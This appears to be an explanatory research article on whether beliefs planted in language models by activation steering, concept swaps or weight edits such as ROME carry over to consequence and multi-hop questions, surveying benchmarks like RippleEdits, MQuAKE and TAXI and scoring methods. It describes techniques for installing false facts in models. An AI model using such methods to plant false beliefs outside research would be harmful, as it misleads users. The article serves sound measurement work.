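# Testing whether a steered belief propagates to its logical consequences and multi-hop questions

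## What it means for a steered belief to propagate

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Steering means changing the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. One use of steering is to make a model answer as if some claim, called the target proposition, were true.

Suppose we steer a model toward the claim "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and it then answers "Rome" to the direct question of which city the tower is in. A person who came to believe the claim would change other answers as well, as the table shows.

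| Question | Usual answer | Answer if the tower is in Rome | Other fact needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Paris | Rome | none |
| Which country is it in? | France | Italy | Rome is in Italy |
| What language do people around it speak? | French | Italian | Romans speak Italian |
| Is it in Paris? | Yes | No | a tower stands in only one city |

The last three are consequence questions, meaning that the target proposition changes their correct answers but none of them asks for it. The country and language questions are also multi-hop questions, because answering them requires linking two facts through a city that is not named in the question (the bridge entity). A steered belief propagates to the extent that these answers change along with the direct one. If a model never learned where Rome is, a wrong answer to the country question does not show that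 the belief failed to propagate. The propagation rate therefore counts only cases where the direct answer flipped and the model has learned the other facts needed.

### Steering, concept swaps and weight edits

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads the vector and adds its own output, which stays there unless a later layer removes it.

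This additive structure is what makes steering simple. Let h be the residual stream at some layer and position, and let v be a vector of the same length that stands for something, such as a city or the property of being true. Steering is then

h ← h + αv

where α sets the strength. Later layers read the added vector just as they would read the output of an earlier layer. There are many recipes for v. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses a plain one among others: record the residual stream just before the model replies to "Tell me about" some concept, then subtract the average over 100 other concepts.

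A concept swap takes one concept out while putting another in. Write v_s for the vector of the concept to remove, v_t for its replacement, and V for the matrix with those two columns. The pseudoinverse of V, written V⁺, gives the two coefficients c = V⁺h that best rebuild h from the two vectors. The swap sets

h ← h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two coefficients. If h held five units of Paris and one of Rome, it now holds one of Paris and five of Rome, and everything orthogonal to those two vectors stays as it was. Plain steering towards Rome leaves most of the Paris component in place, where later layers can still read it. That could matter a good deal when the question is whether the tower is in Paris.

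A weight edit changes the model itself, so it stays in place for every later prompt, whereas steering lasts only while researchers add the vector. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a well-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites feed-forward weights so that the model links a subject to a new object. In the standard demonstration, the edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

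### Why a changed direct answer is weak evidence

To answer "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, a model only has to give that token the highest probability. Steering might do this by changing whatever the model uses to work out the tower's location, or it might just make "Rome" more probable on any topic. The model gives the same answer to the direct question in both cases.

Weight edits have produced failures of this sort. The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome*, which tests ROME mostly on GPT-2, reports that in a hackathon project, after an edit moved the Louvre to Rome, the model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The post also describes edits that did not carry over to related prompts. When a prompt left out the words "Eiffel Tower", the edited model behaved as if it had not been edited and talked about the Colosseum. When asked about Paris, it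 still put the tower there. These examples are single prompts tested after weight edits, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it happens under steering.

Word-boosting is also a problem when training steering vectors. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) describes vectors trained to make a model attribute a new property to an entity. The training objective rewards a chosen completion and penalises changes to the model's predictions at the tokens between the entity and the completion. Without this penalty, training could settle on a vector that makes the model predict the target word everywhere.

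Consequence questions help because their answers, "Italy", "Italian" and "no", are different tokens from "Rome". But text about Rome often contains "Italy" and "Italian", so a Rome vector may well make those words more likely too. The Paris question, whose answer is "no", doesn't have this problem, though a model that guesses between yes and no will get it right half the time.

### Information a probe can decode and information the model uses

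A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from activations. Researchers might train one on residual-stream vectors from true and false statements, then use the direction it finds as v. High accuracy shows that the probe can extract the information from the activations, but not that later layers use it. For this reason, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) does not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour.

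Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, uses the information that probes can detect in it. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected the activations so that the probe no longer worked, and repeated this until no new probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. Deleting fine-grained part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 56.5%. A probe could detect phrase beginnings with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing, but deleting that information left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%.

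However, the deletion took place just before BERT's word-prediction step, so earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also found the original deletion method imprecise. In two of three tests, random deletions did more damage than the targeted ones. This is a bigger problem for the large drops than for the phrase result, because imprecise deletion should cause damage, and deleting the phrase boundaries caused none.

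The same gap appears in probes for truth, which matter more for steering beliefs. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a True/False probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes each activation as a combination of a few active features. Deleting features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. Steering along such a probe's direction therefore probably puts part of the push into components the model barely uses.

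A failed attempt to steer is hard to interpret. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout from the model's reasoning tokens predicted fairly well how settled its choice of action was (a rank correlation of 0.77). But adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. According to the study, this doesn't establish that the representation is causally irrelevant, because it tried only certain layers and directions and had no steering vector known to work on that model. A model can also use information at layers where probes read it poorly, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found in the middle layers of image models that count objects.

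In the Claude study, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations while it read the question. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. Across eight passages, the researchers could read the language's name from the activations about equally often in all the tasks, but the swap changed only the answers that reported the language or reasoned from it.

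Whether a model uses a piece of information depends on the task. Steering could change the vector a model uses to name the tower's city without changing whatever it uses to describe the nearby streets. The direct question tests one use of the information, and each consequence question can test another.

### Belief as a state that guides many answers

"Belief" here means an internal state that guides a model's answers to many different questions. The tests don't depend on whether a model believes anything the way a person does, which is disputed.

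Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn a similar idea into a measurement. They studied three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. They took 500 cases in each domain and gave a range of models 16 differently framed prompts about each case. Some prompts ask for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder use some of the answers to infer a degree of belief for each case, a single number between 0 and 1, and then use that number to predict the remaining answers. They require the tendency towards each answer to rise or fall steadily with the number. Without some such restriction the test would be uninformative, because a sufficiently flexible formula can encode any behaviour in one number.

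For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases well, with concordance scores of 0.8 to 0.95 (1 is perfect), and adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Weaker models did much worse. This is good evidence that one state can summarise many answers, at least for yes-or-no unknowns, but it comes from observing outputs. Steering experiments instead set an internal state and check whether the answers change together. A model could pass Smolin and Wilder's test and still change only its direct answer under steering. The vector would then probably have missed the state that coordinates the answers.

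The steering strength, α, also matters. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats steering as a shift in a model's degree of belief in a concept, and predicts behaviour from the size of the steering vector and the length of the context. In this account, behaviour can change abruptly past a threshold, so a consequence that is absent at one value of α may appear at a higher one. The study leaves open whether the directions that respond to steering encode the whole belief.

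### The origin of the test

Researchers have been changing a model's answer to one claim and then checking its answers to claims that follow from it since at least *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021). They changed the weights, rather than the activations, of small models with about 100 million parameters. Their data paired statements such as "A viper is a vertebrate" with consequences such as "A viper has a brain".

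Before any update, a model that judged the first statement of a pair correctly also judged the second correctly 85.6% of the time. A model that denies the second statement should also deny the first, so if it denies that vipers have brains, it should deny that they are vertebrates. The models did this in only 16.5% of cases. That is poor consistency for something called a belief, and Hase and colleagues conclude that "belief-likeness comes in degrees".

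They then corrected statements that the models had wrongly judged false. The updates succeeded on the statements themselves essentially every time. On the entailed statements, success ranged from 72% to 76% depending on the method. Their own method reached 75.5%, a gain of about 17 points, since the models had already given the required answer to 58.3% of those statements before the update. After ten updates in a row, success on entailed statements fell to between 49% and 61%.

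Hase and colleagues also flipped 8,642 statements one at a time and recorded which other answers changed. They found 9.71 million links between statements, about 13% of those possible, and could see no reason why some statements affected each other and others didn't. Some of the entailed answers may therefore have changed by accident, so a test of propagation needs unrelated questions as well as consequence questions. Later work on model editing took up the idea of propagation. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023), which presents the RippleEdits benchmark, uses "ripple effects" to mean the further changes that an edit should cause.

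### A statement's truth, a particular fact, or a concept in use

Steering experiments differ in what they change, and this affects what a passed consequence question can show.

Some experiments steer the truth value of a statement. Here v points from the activations of false statements towards those of true ones, and researchers add it while the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Because v isn't specific to towers or cities, it could make almost any statement look truer, including "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", so it is important to also ask the model about negations and incompatible claims.

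Other experiments steer one particular fact. REMEDI, a method from Hernandez and colleagues, adds W·h_attr + b to an entity's representation, h_entity. For the tower, h_attr would be the model's encoding of "is in Rome", and W and b are learned in training. The change applies to one token at one layer, so it ties Rome to the tower specifically and comes closest to installing the target proposition itself.

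A concept swap changes a concept the model is currently reasoning with. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in its activations changes the answer to 6. The swap replaces the animal in the middle of the calculation without teaching the model anything false about spiders. Swapping Paris for Rome while the model works out which country the Eiffel Tower is in might likewise produce "Italy", but the same swap could also make the model answer "the Tiber" when asked which river runs through Paris. "Italy" would then show that later steps can use the substituted city, but it would be weak evidence that the model had come to believe the tower is in Rome.

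## Choosing the questions a steered belief should change

To test whether the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome has propagated, researchers need some questions whose answers should change and others whose answers should not. Most published question sets come from research on weight edits, but they suit steering too, because a claim's consequences don't depend on how researchers got the model to accept it.

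### From a knowledge graph to a question set

A knowledge graph is a database that records facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris). The object of one triple can be the subject of another, such as (Paris, country, France), so the facts join up into chains. Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, in four steps. For the Eiffel Tower, the steps would go like this:

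1. Choose a fact: (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris).
2. Swap the object for one that appears with the same relation elsewhere in the graph, here Rome. This keeps out changes like putting the Eiffel Tower "in Donald Trump", which Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, give as an example of a bad edit.
3. Collect the neighbouring facts. Triples that start from Rome, such as (Rome, river, Tiber), lead to questions about the tower's new surroundings. Triples that end at the tower, such as (Le Jules Verne, location, Eiffel Tower), lead to questions about things connected with it, in this case a restaurant.
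4. Turn the results into sentences, using one hand-written template for each relation.

The third step also takes human judgement. For each relation, Cohen and colleagues listed the other relations that depend on it, with a rule for working out the new answers. If someone turns out to have a different mother, for instance, their siblings, aunts and uncles may change too. They used relations that aren't on the list for the questions whose answers should stay the same. If the list misses a real dependency, a model will lose points for drawing a correct inference.

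RippleEdits covers 54 relations and has, on average, 19 to 27 questions per change. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 of the questions by hand and found that all of them made sense and 98.5% were grammatical. They checked whether the entities suited the relations, but not whether each answer follows from the change.

The questions also stay within two hops of the changed fact, but some changes have consequences well beyond that. Moving Rome from Italy to France, one of the paper's examples, would change the country of the Colosseum, the language spoken in Rome and many other facts. Any question set is therefore a sample of the consequences, and the propagation rate will depend partly on which ones the researchers picked.

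### The six RippleEdits criteria

Cohen and colleagues sort their questions into six kinds.

| Criterion | What it tests | Example question | Answer if the tower is in Rome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical generalization | Rules that the relation obeys | Is the Eiffel Tower in Italy? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | The changed fact as the first hop | Which river runs through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands? | The Tiber |
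| Compositionality II | The changed fact as the second hop | Which city is home to the landmark that houses the restaurant Le Jules Verne? | Rome |
| Subject aliasing | Another name for the subject | In which city is La Tour Eiffel? | Rome |
| Preservation | Other objects of the same relation | Name a landmark in Rome other than the Eiffel Tower. | The Colosseum, for example |
| Relation specificity | Facts that don't depend on the change | Whose company built the Eiffel Tower? | Gustave Eiffel's |

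The first question relies on location being transitive. If the tower is in Rome and Rome is in Italy, the tower is in Italy. Preservation applies only to relations that can have several objects. The tower stands in one city, so the preservation example uses the reverse relation, from a city to its landmarks. Rome has many landmarks, and adding the tower shouldn't remove the Colosseum. Preservation and relation specificity are controls for detecting steering that changes too much.

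In a compositionality I question, the changed fact is the first hop, so the model has to get from the tower to Rome and then from Rome to the Tiber. In a compositionality II question, it is the second hop, so the model has to get from the restaurant to the tower and then from the tower to Rome.

This order matters for steering. The answer to a compositionality II question is always the new object itself, so a vector that only makes "Rome" more likely could pass the test. The question also never names the tower. REMEDI adds its vector at the token that names the entity, so it would have no place to add it here, and a wrong answer would tell us little about how the model stores the tower's location. Aliases raise a similar difficulty. If researchers steer at the words "La Tour Eiffel" instead, they are only repeating the direct question under another name.

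### Longer chains

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built questions from chains of two, three or four facts. They used 37 Wikidata relations and the 20% of entities with the most links, and had ChatGPT write three phrasings of each question. Then they changed one or more facts in each chain and worked out the new answer.

One of their questions asks where the company that employed WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The correct answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and worked for Pixar, which is based there. They changed the creator to James Watt, who worked for the University of Glasgow, and changed the university's headquarters to Beijing, so the answer became Beijing.

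The dataset has 9,218 invented cases, plus 1,868 based on real events such as Rishi Sunak becoming the British prime minister. Only 3,755 of the invented cases change a single fact, and these are the easiest to reuse for steering because the others would need several steering vectors at once.

For the tower, a three-hop question might ask for the national anthem of the country where it stands. The model would have to go from the tower to Rome, from Rome to Italy, and from Italy to "Il Canto degli Italiani". A vector that boosts words related to Rome is less likely to produce that answer than to produce "Italy". But a longer chain also gives the model more chances to fail for reasons unrelated to the tower.

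Asking about each hop separately can show where a model fails on a multi-hop question. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses this method on 240 two-hop questions from MQuAKE in which the changed fact comes first and 359 in which it comes second. For each question, the researchers ask a rephrased question about the changed fact, a question about the unchanged fact, and the two-hop question itself. If a model answers both single questions correctly but fails the two-hop question, it can recall both facts but isn't combining them.

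### Negations, rival answers and reverse questions

Triples record only positive facts, so researchers have to write negations themselves. If the steered belief is that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome" should become false and "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris" should become true.

"Is it in Paris?" tests a mutually exclusive alternative, a claim that can't be true alongside the target proposition. Whether two answers exclude each other depends on the relation. A person has one date of birth but can have several siblings, so giving the musician Prince a new sibling shouldn't remove his old ones. For location, it also depends on which places are compared, since the tower can't be in both Rome and Paris but can be in Rome, Italy and Europe at once.

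Paris is the most useful rival because it is the true answer. A model that puts the tower in both cities has added the new fact without giving up the old one. Asking about Berlin, where the answer should be no both before and after steering, would reveal a model that now says yes to any city.

A reverse question, such as "Which famous iron tower stands in Rome?", starts from the other end of the fact. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, test each edit in both directions. After making a Labrador a cow, for example, they use the prompts "A labrador is a type of" and "One type of cow is a". Failures on reverse questions are hard to interpret because models can struggle with them even for ordinary facts. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, cite research on models that know "A is B" but not "B is A". It therefore makes sense to check first that the unsteered model can name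 the iron tower in Paris.

### Properties that come with a category

TAXI tests consequences that follow from category membership rather than from chains of facts about named entities. Members of a category share properties, so moving something into a new category should change many of its properties together. If a cobra were a dog, for example, it would bark and play fetch. Powell and colleagues wrote 976 such changes by hand, covering 164 subjects, 41 categories and 183 properties. Each change stays within a broad group, so an animal becomes another kind of animal and a drink another kind of drink.

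Let P_old be the set of properties of the old category and P_new the set for the new one. Powell and colleagues score two sets of questions separately:

- Consistency is accuracy on properties in P_new but not in P_old, which the subject should gain.
- Invariance is accuracy on properties in both sets, which the subject should keep.

Suppose we steered a model to treat the Eiffel Tower as a lighthouse. It should now answer that the tower guides ships, which tests consistency, and still answer that the tower is tall, which tests invariance. If we scored these together, a model could score fairly well without changing any of its answers.

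The questions are multiple choice. The wrong options include the subject's original category or properties, so a model that still relies on the old category can choose an answer that fits it. The other wrong options are two to four random alternatives.

Powell and colleagues also gave the test to 19 people, who each answered 100 questions after being told to imagine that the subject belonged to the new category. They got 86.8% right, which suggests that the expected answers are reasonable and gives a more realistic target for models than 100%.

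### Screening the questions

Many questions generated from a knowledge graph can't test propagation. The first screen removes those that depend on other facts the model doesn't know. Liu and colleagues say many RippleEdits questions have this problem because they involve obscure entities.

Zhong and colleagues dropped every chain containing a fact that GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model they mainly tested, couldn't recall. Cohen and colleagues screened separately for each model, keeping only cases where the edit had worked on the direct question and the model had answered the test question correctly beforehand. For GPT-2 XL, this left 29% of the questions about facts recently added to Wikidata and 71% of those about popular subjects. For the much larger GPT-3, it left 55% of the recent-fact questions and 94% of the popular-subject ones. Fewer questions are therefore likely to be discarded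 if the steered belief is about a famous subject like the Eiffel Tower.

The unsteered model must also be able to combine the facts it knows. Before any edit, GPT-J could recall every fact in the MQuAKE chains, but it answered only 40.5% of the multi-hop questions, even though one correct answer out of three phrasings was enough. If a model can't combine facts about the real world, its failures after steering aren't evidence about the steered belief. For the river question, researchers could ask the unsteered model which river runs through the city where the Colosseum stands. If it doesn't answer "the Tiber", they should drop the question.

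The drawback of screening each model separately is that each model ends up with a different test. Liu and colleagues chose not to filter RippleEdits, so that every editing method would be tested on the same questions. They then built a second dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, from facts that models were likely to know. From 760 real entities and 48 relations, they kept 189 entities and 38 relations that a small language model could answer questions about. They invented people and companies with links to those entities. One invented person, Elizabeth Ruiz, was born in Kenya and spent most of her adult life in Malaysia, and a question asks for the capital of the country where she spent most of her adult life.

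A second screen removes questions that have the same answer whether or not the steered belief is true. The answer to "Which continent is the Eiffel Tower on?" is Europe whether the tower is in Paris or Rome. Questions about the local currency or time zone fail for the same reason, because France and Italy share both. Zhong and colleagues kept a change only if it gave the chain a new final answer. The continent question can still serve as a control, because if the steered model answers "Asia", steering has changed too much.

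### Answers the model can copy

The answer shouldn't appear in the target proposition either. Liu and colleagues found that 31.9% of the questions in their RippleEdits test set, controls included, had a correct answer that appeared word for word in the sentence stating the edit. The share was 11.7% for compositionality I, 55.2% for logical generalization, and 100% for compositionality II and subject aliasing, because the answer to those last two kinds is the new object. Across these four kinds of question, whose answers should change, the share works out to about 46%.

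Pooling copyable questions with the other questions that should change can make a method look much better than it is. When Liu and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the edit sentences, its accuracy rose from 11.6% to 76.0% on copyable questions but fell from 9.2% to 7.8% on the others. Pooled accuracy would have risen from about 10% to 39%, which looks like decent propagation even though there was none.

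Steering may give the model no sentence to copy, but the vector can favour "Rome" just as strongly, so researchers should set aside every question with that answer. Some are easy to miss, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?", which leads from the tower to Rome, then to Italy, and back to Rome.

### How many questions survive

In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) applied several of these screens together. They gave models passages that plant a false fact, such as that the BBC develops macOS, and wrote 21 question templates about the planted object. One question is which country the company that developed macOS is based in. None of the questions names the BBC, so the model has to accept the planted fact to answer with the BBC's country.

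They first asked the model for the other fact without showing it the passage, and dropped any question that it refused to answer or hedged on. They used the model's own reply, shortened by hand, as the correct answer. That reply suits a test of belief better than an answer from Wikidata would. If a model believes that the BBC developed macOS but has the wrong founding date for the BBC, then to be consistent it should give that same date when asked when the developer of macOS was founded.

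Then they removed questions where:

- the real and planted objects have the same answer;
- the answer appears in the passage;
- the model already gives the answer with the passage alone, before they try to make it follow the passage more closely.

For steering, the last screen would mean dropping questions that the unsteered model already answers as if the tower were in Rome.

Most passages had 11 usable questions left out of 21, and a few had 9 or 10. Ho and colleagues had picked passages that supported as many screened questions as possible, so other facts may well have fewer usable questions. With about ten questions per target proposition, one or two answers can noticeably shift the propagation rate, so it helps to test many targets.

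Wang and colleagues found that weight edits mostly disturb facts whose embeddings (the model's vector representations of them) resemble the edited fact's. Steering could plausibly do the same, so good controls for the Eiffel Tower would include the locations of the Louvre, which is also in Paris, and Tokyo Tower, which is a similar structure. RippleEdits doesn't check distant facts, such as whether changing the capital of France alters the population of Poland.

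### When the right answer is open

Suppose a steered model puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still says the tower is in France. The screens above would count this as a failure to propagate, but the model could be consistent if it now also places Rome in France.

Philosophers have long studied how a rational agent should revise its beliefs when new information contradicts old ones. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) applies this work to language models. In the classical theory, the agent should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value. If a model is steered to believe that a tower from another country is in Rome, the theory would favour concluding that the tower is in Italy over concluding that Rome is in the other country, because moving Rome would change far more facts than moving one tower.

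Researchers can also ask the steered model which country Rome is in. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* tests its unchanged hop in much the same way. If the model answers "Italy", putting the tower in France is inconsistent. If it answers "France", the steering has changed the model's belief about Rome, which is a different failure.

However, Hase and colleagues argue that there is often no agreed answer to test against. Suppose we learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it's often unclear which world that is.

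Negative claims are especially hard to test because they leave open what is true instead. If we steer a model to treat "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as false, the tower could be anywhere else, even in another French city such as Lyon. Steering towards "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" gives the tower a specific location, so researchers have much more to test.

The right revision can also depend on what else the model believes. Hase and colleagues point out that two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they start with different background beliefs. A strange answer after steering could therefore be a sensible inference from unusual background beliefs. They recommend checking the relevant beliefs, by prompting or probing, before calling such an answer a failure.

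Other consequences are only probable. For example, experts may disagree about how likely a newly discovered species is to be venomous, given that it's a vertebrate. If their estimates cluster around two different values, the average represents neither group.

Even the tower example doesn't specify how the tower came to be in Rome. Gustave Eiffel's company may have built it there, or someone may have moved it there later. If someone moved it, the company still built it for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris, but if the company built it in Rome, the tower probably had some other purpose. So whether a question about why the company built the tower is a consequence question or a control depends on which history we imagine.

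One reply is to specify a whole scenario instead of a single sentence. Hase and colleagues list missing context among the problems with model editing, because a claim such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. We could say that Eiffel's company built the tower in Rome for an Italian exhibition, that Paris never had one, and that Rome is still the capital of Italy. The question about the World's Fair then has a clear answer.

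Controlled RippleEdit avoids some of the same trouble more simply by using invented people. The model has no earlier beliefs about Elizabeth Ruiz, so it doesn't have to give any up when the edit places her birth in Kenya. The human results from TAXI suggest that people mostly agree about simple changes without a detailed scenario, at least when they choose from a short list of answers.

Each detail added to a scenario is another answer the model can repeat without inferring anything. Researchers can put a paragraph of detail into a prompt or a set of training documents, but a steering vector made from one proposition may not encode all of it. If they make a vector from the whole scenario, they need direct questions about each part to find out which parts took effect. Some claims would also need a scenario too long to write. A scenario in which the moon is made of cheese, another of Hase and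 colleagues' examples, would have to specify what the Apollo missions brought back, among other things.

Hase and colleagues propose building an artificial world in which the right answers are known exactly. They generated sentences about Wikidata entities, with dependencies they had chosen. For instance, someone who studied at a particular school of architecture is likely but not certain to be an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities in light of evidence, to the same data. They then tested weight edits against the exact probability that each related claim should have after a change, calculated with the Bayesian model. This removes the dispute over the right answers, but only for a language model that knows nothing beyond its artificial world.

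With an ordinary pretrained model, the safest questions are those that have the same answer in every plausible version of the change. The answer to "Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris?" is no whether Eiffel's company built the tower in Rome or someone moved it there. The answer to the question about its country is Italy in both cases, provided the steered model still places Rome in Italy.

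## Scoring propagation and detecting false passes

The obvious score for propagation is the share of the steered model's consequence answers that changed as they should, but it depends heavily on which cases go into the denominator.

### Counting the right cases

In an example of the propagation rate with invented numbers, researchers steer a model towards 200 false facts, each of which puts a landmark in a new city. They then ask one consequence question about each landmark: which country is it in?

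| Stage | Number of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Facts the researchers steered | 200 |
| Direct answer flipped to the new city | 160 |
| Of those 160, the model knows the new city's country | 120 |
| Of those 120, the steered model names the new country | 66 |

The propagation rate is 66/120, or 55%. The denominator excludes 40 cases where steering failed to produce the belief and 40 where the model lacked a fact it needed. Counting those 80 cases as failures would lower the rate to 66/200, or 33%.

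The rate is hard to interpret without the counts. A vector that flips only ten direct answers out of 200 could score 100% on those ten, and they may be facts the model holds so loosely that anything would shift them. To compare two steering methods fairly, researchers can use only the facts for which both methods flipped the direct answer. The 40 cases that didn't flip are also worth checking, because if the model often names the new country for landmarks it still places in the old city, the vector is probably just making country names more likely.

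With 120 cases, a rate of 55% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 64%. Asking five questions about each landmark doesn't give five times as much evidence, because answers about the same landmark tend to be correlated.

### Scoring degrees of belief

Counting flips ignores a rise in probability from 1% to 49% but gives full credit for a rise from 49% to 51%. A graded score uses the probabilities themselves. Let p be the target proposition, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and q a consequence, "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy". Write P for the unsteered model's probabilities and P′ for the steered model's. Jeffrey's rule, which comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, gives the value that P′(q) should take:

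P′(q) = P(q | p) P′(p) + P(q | not p) P′(not p)

Suppose the unsteered model gives q a probability of 0.98 if the tower is in Rome and 0.02 if it isn't, and steering raises the probability of p to 0.8. (These numbers are invented too.) Then the steered model should give q a probability of

0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788

Researchers compare this probability with the one they measure. If p had a probability of 0.01 before steering, q should have started at about 0.03, so the expected rise in q is about 0.76. A measured probability of 0.41 for q would be a rise of 0.38, half of what the rule requires.

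Jeffrey's rule assumes that steering changes how likely p is but not how likely q is given p. If the vector also makes the model place Rome in France, the assumption fails and 0.788 is the wrong target.

The conditional probabilities are the hardest part to measure. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests whether a model's beliefs survive when it supposes other things to be true, estimates them in two ways. The main method is to write the condition into a sentence, such as "If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is in Italy", and use a probe to estimate how true the model takes the sentence to be. The other is to use a probe to estimate the probability of each combination of the two statements, then calculate the conditional probability from those. For a steered falsehood, the second method requires dividing by the tiny probability that the unsteered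 model gives to p, so small errors in the probe could become large errors in the result.

Researchers should also measure the probabilities of p and q in the same way. As Hase and colleagues point out, a model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by writing that it is 80% sure. These two measures can differ. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B how often a biased coin lands heads, and the probability it gave to heads as the next token hardly changed with the stated rate (a slope of 0.01, where 1 would mean that it followed the rate exactly). Yet the explicit estimates of Llama and two other small models followed stated rates with slopes of at least 0.5. If researchers read P′(p) from token probabilities and P′(q) from written estimates, a mismatch might have nothing to do with propagation.

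Testing several steering strengths is stricter than testing one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* models steering as a shift in a concept's log-odds. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with Llama's behaviour, averaged over five sets of questions about personality and values. If steering works similarly on facts, researchers can find strengths that put P′(p) at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. By Jeffrey's rule, P′(q) should then rise in a straight line with P′(p). If P′(q) stays low until P′(p) is almost 1 and then jumps, the vector may be affecting q separately.

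### Coherence constraints

Some checks don't require any conditional probabilities:

- P(p) + P(not p) = 1
- P(q) ≥ P(p) whenever p entails q

A steered model that gives 0.8 to "The tower is in Rome" and 0.7 to "The tower is not in Rome" breaks the first constraint. This could happen if the vector makes every statement look truer. A model that gives 0.8 to "The tower is in Rome" but 0.3 to "The tower is in Rome or Milan" breaks the second.

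The second constraint applies only when the entailment is strict. In the example above, Jeffrey's rule gave Italy a probability of 0.788, slightly below the 0.8 for Rome. These probabilities are consistent because a tower in Rome must be in Italy only if Rome is in Italy, and the invented model gave that a probability slightly below 1.

A model that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 satisfies both constraints, so they can reveal incoherence but can't show that a belief has spread.

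### Edited models against exact Bayesian answers

Hase and colleagues used both kinds of score in their artificial world, where a person's school affects their likely occupation. Their Bayesian model finds the right probability for an occupation by multiplying the probability that the person attended each school by the share of that school's students with that occupation, then adding up the results. This is Jeffrey's rule with many alternatives instead of two.

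Their language model had 83 million parameters and memorised over 90% of the 100,000 facts about this world. They then edited facts with a small weight update similar to ROME. For each edit, they gave the Bayesian model just enough evidence to raise the new fact's probability to at least 0.95. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's school, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new school but didn't infer the new occupation.

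The results below cover the edits that should have changed the answer about the dependent fact, such as the occupation.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the dependent fact | 97% | 1% |
| Accuracy on the same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| Average error in the dependent fact's probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |
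| Average departure from P(p) + P(not p) = 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Propagation failed almost completely, but accuracy on dependent facts was still 76% across all edits, including those that should not have changed the dependent answer. This is another reason to score those edits separately.

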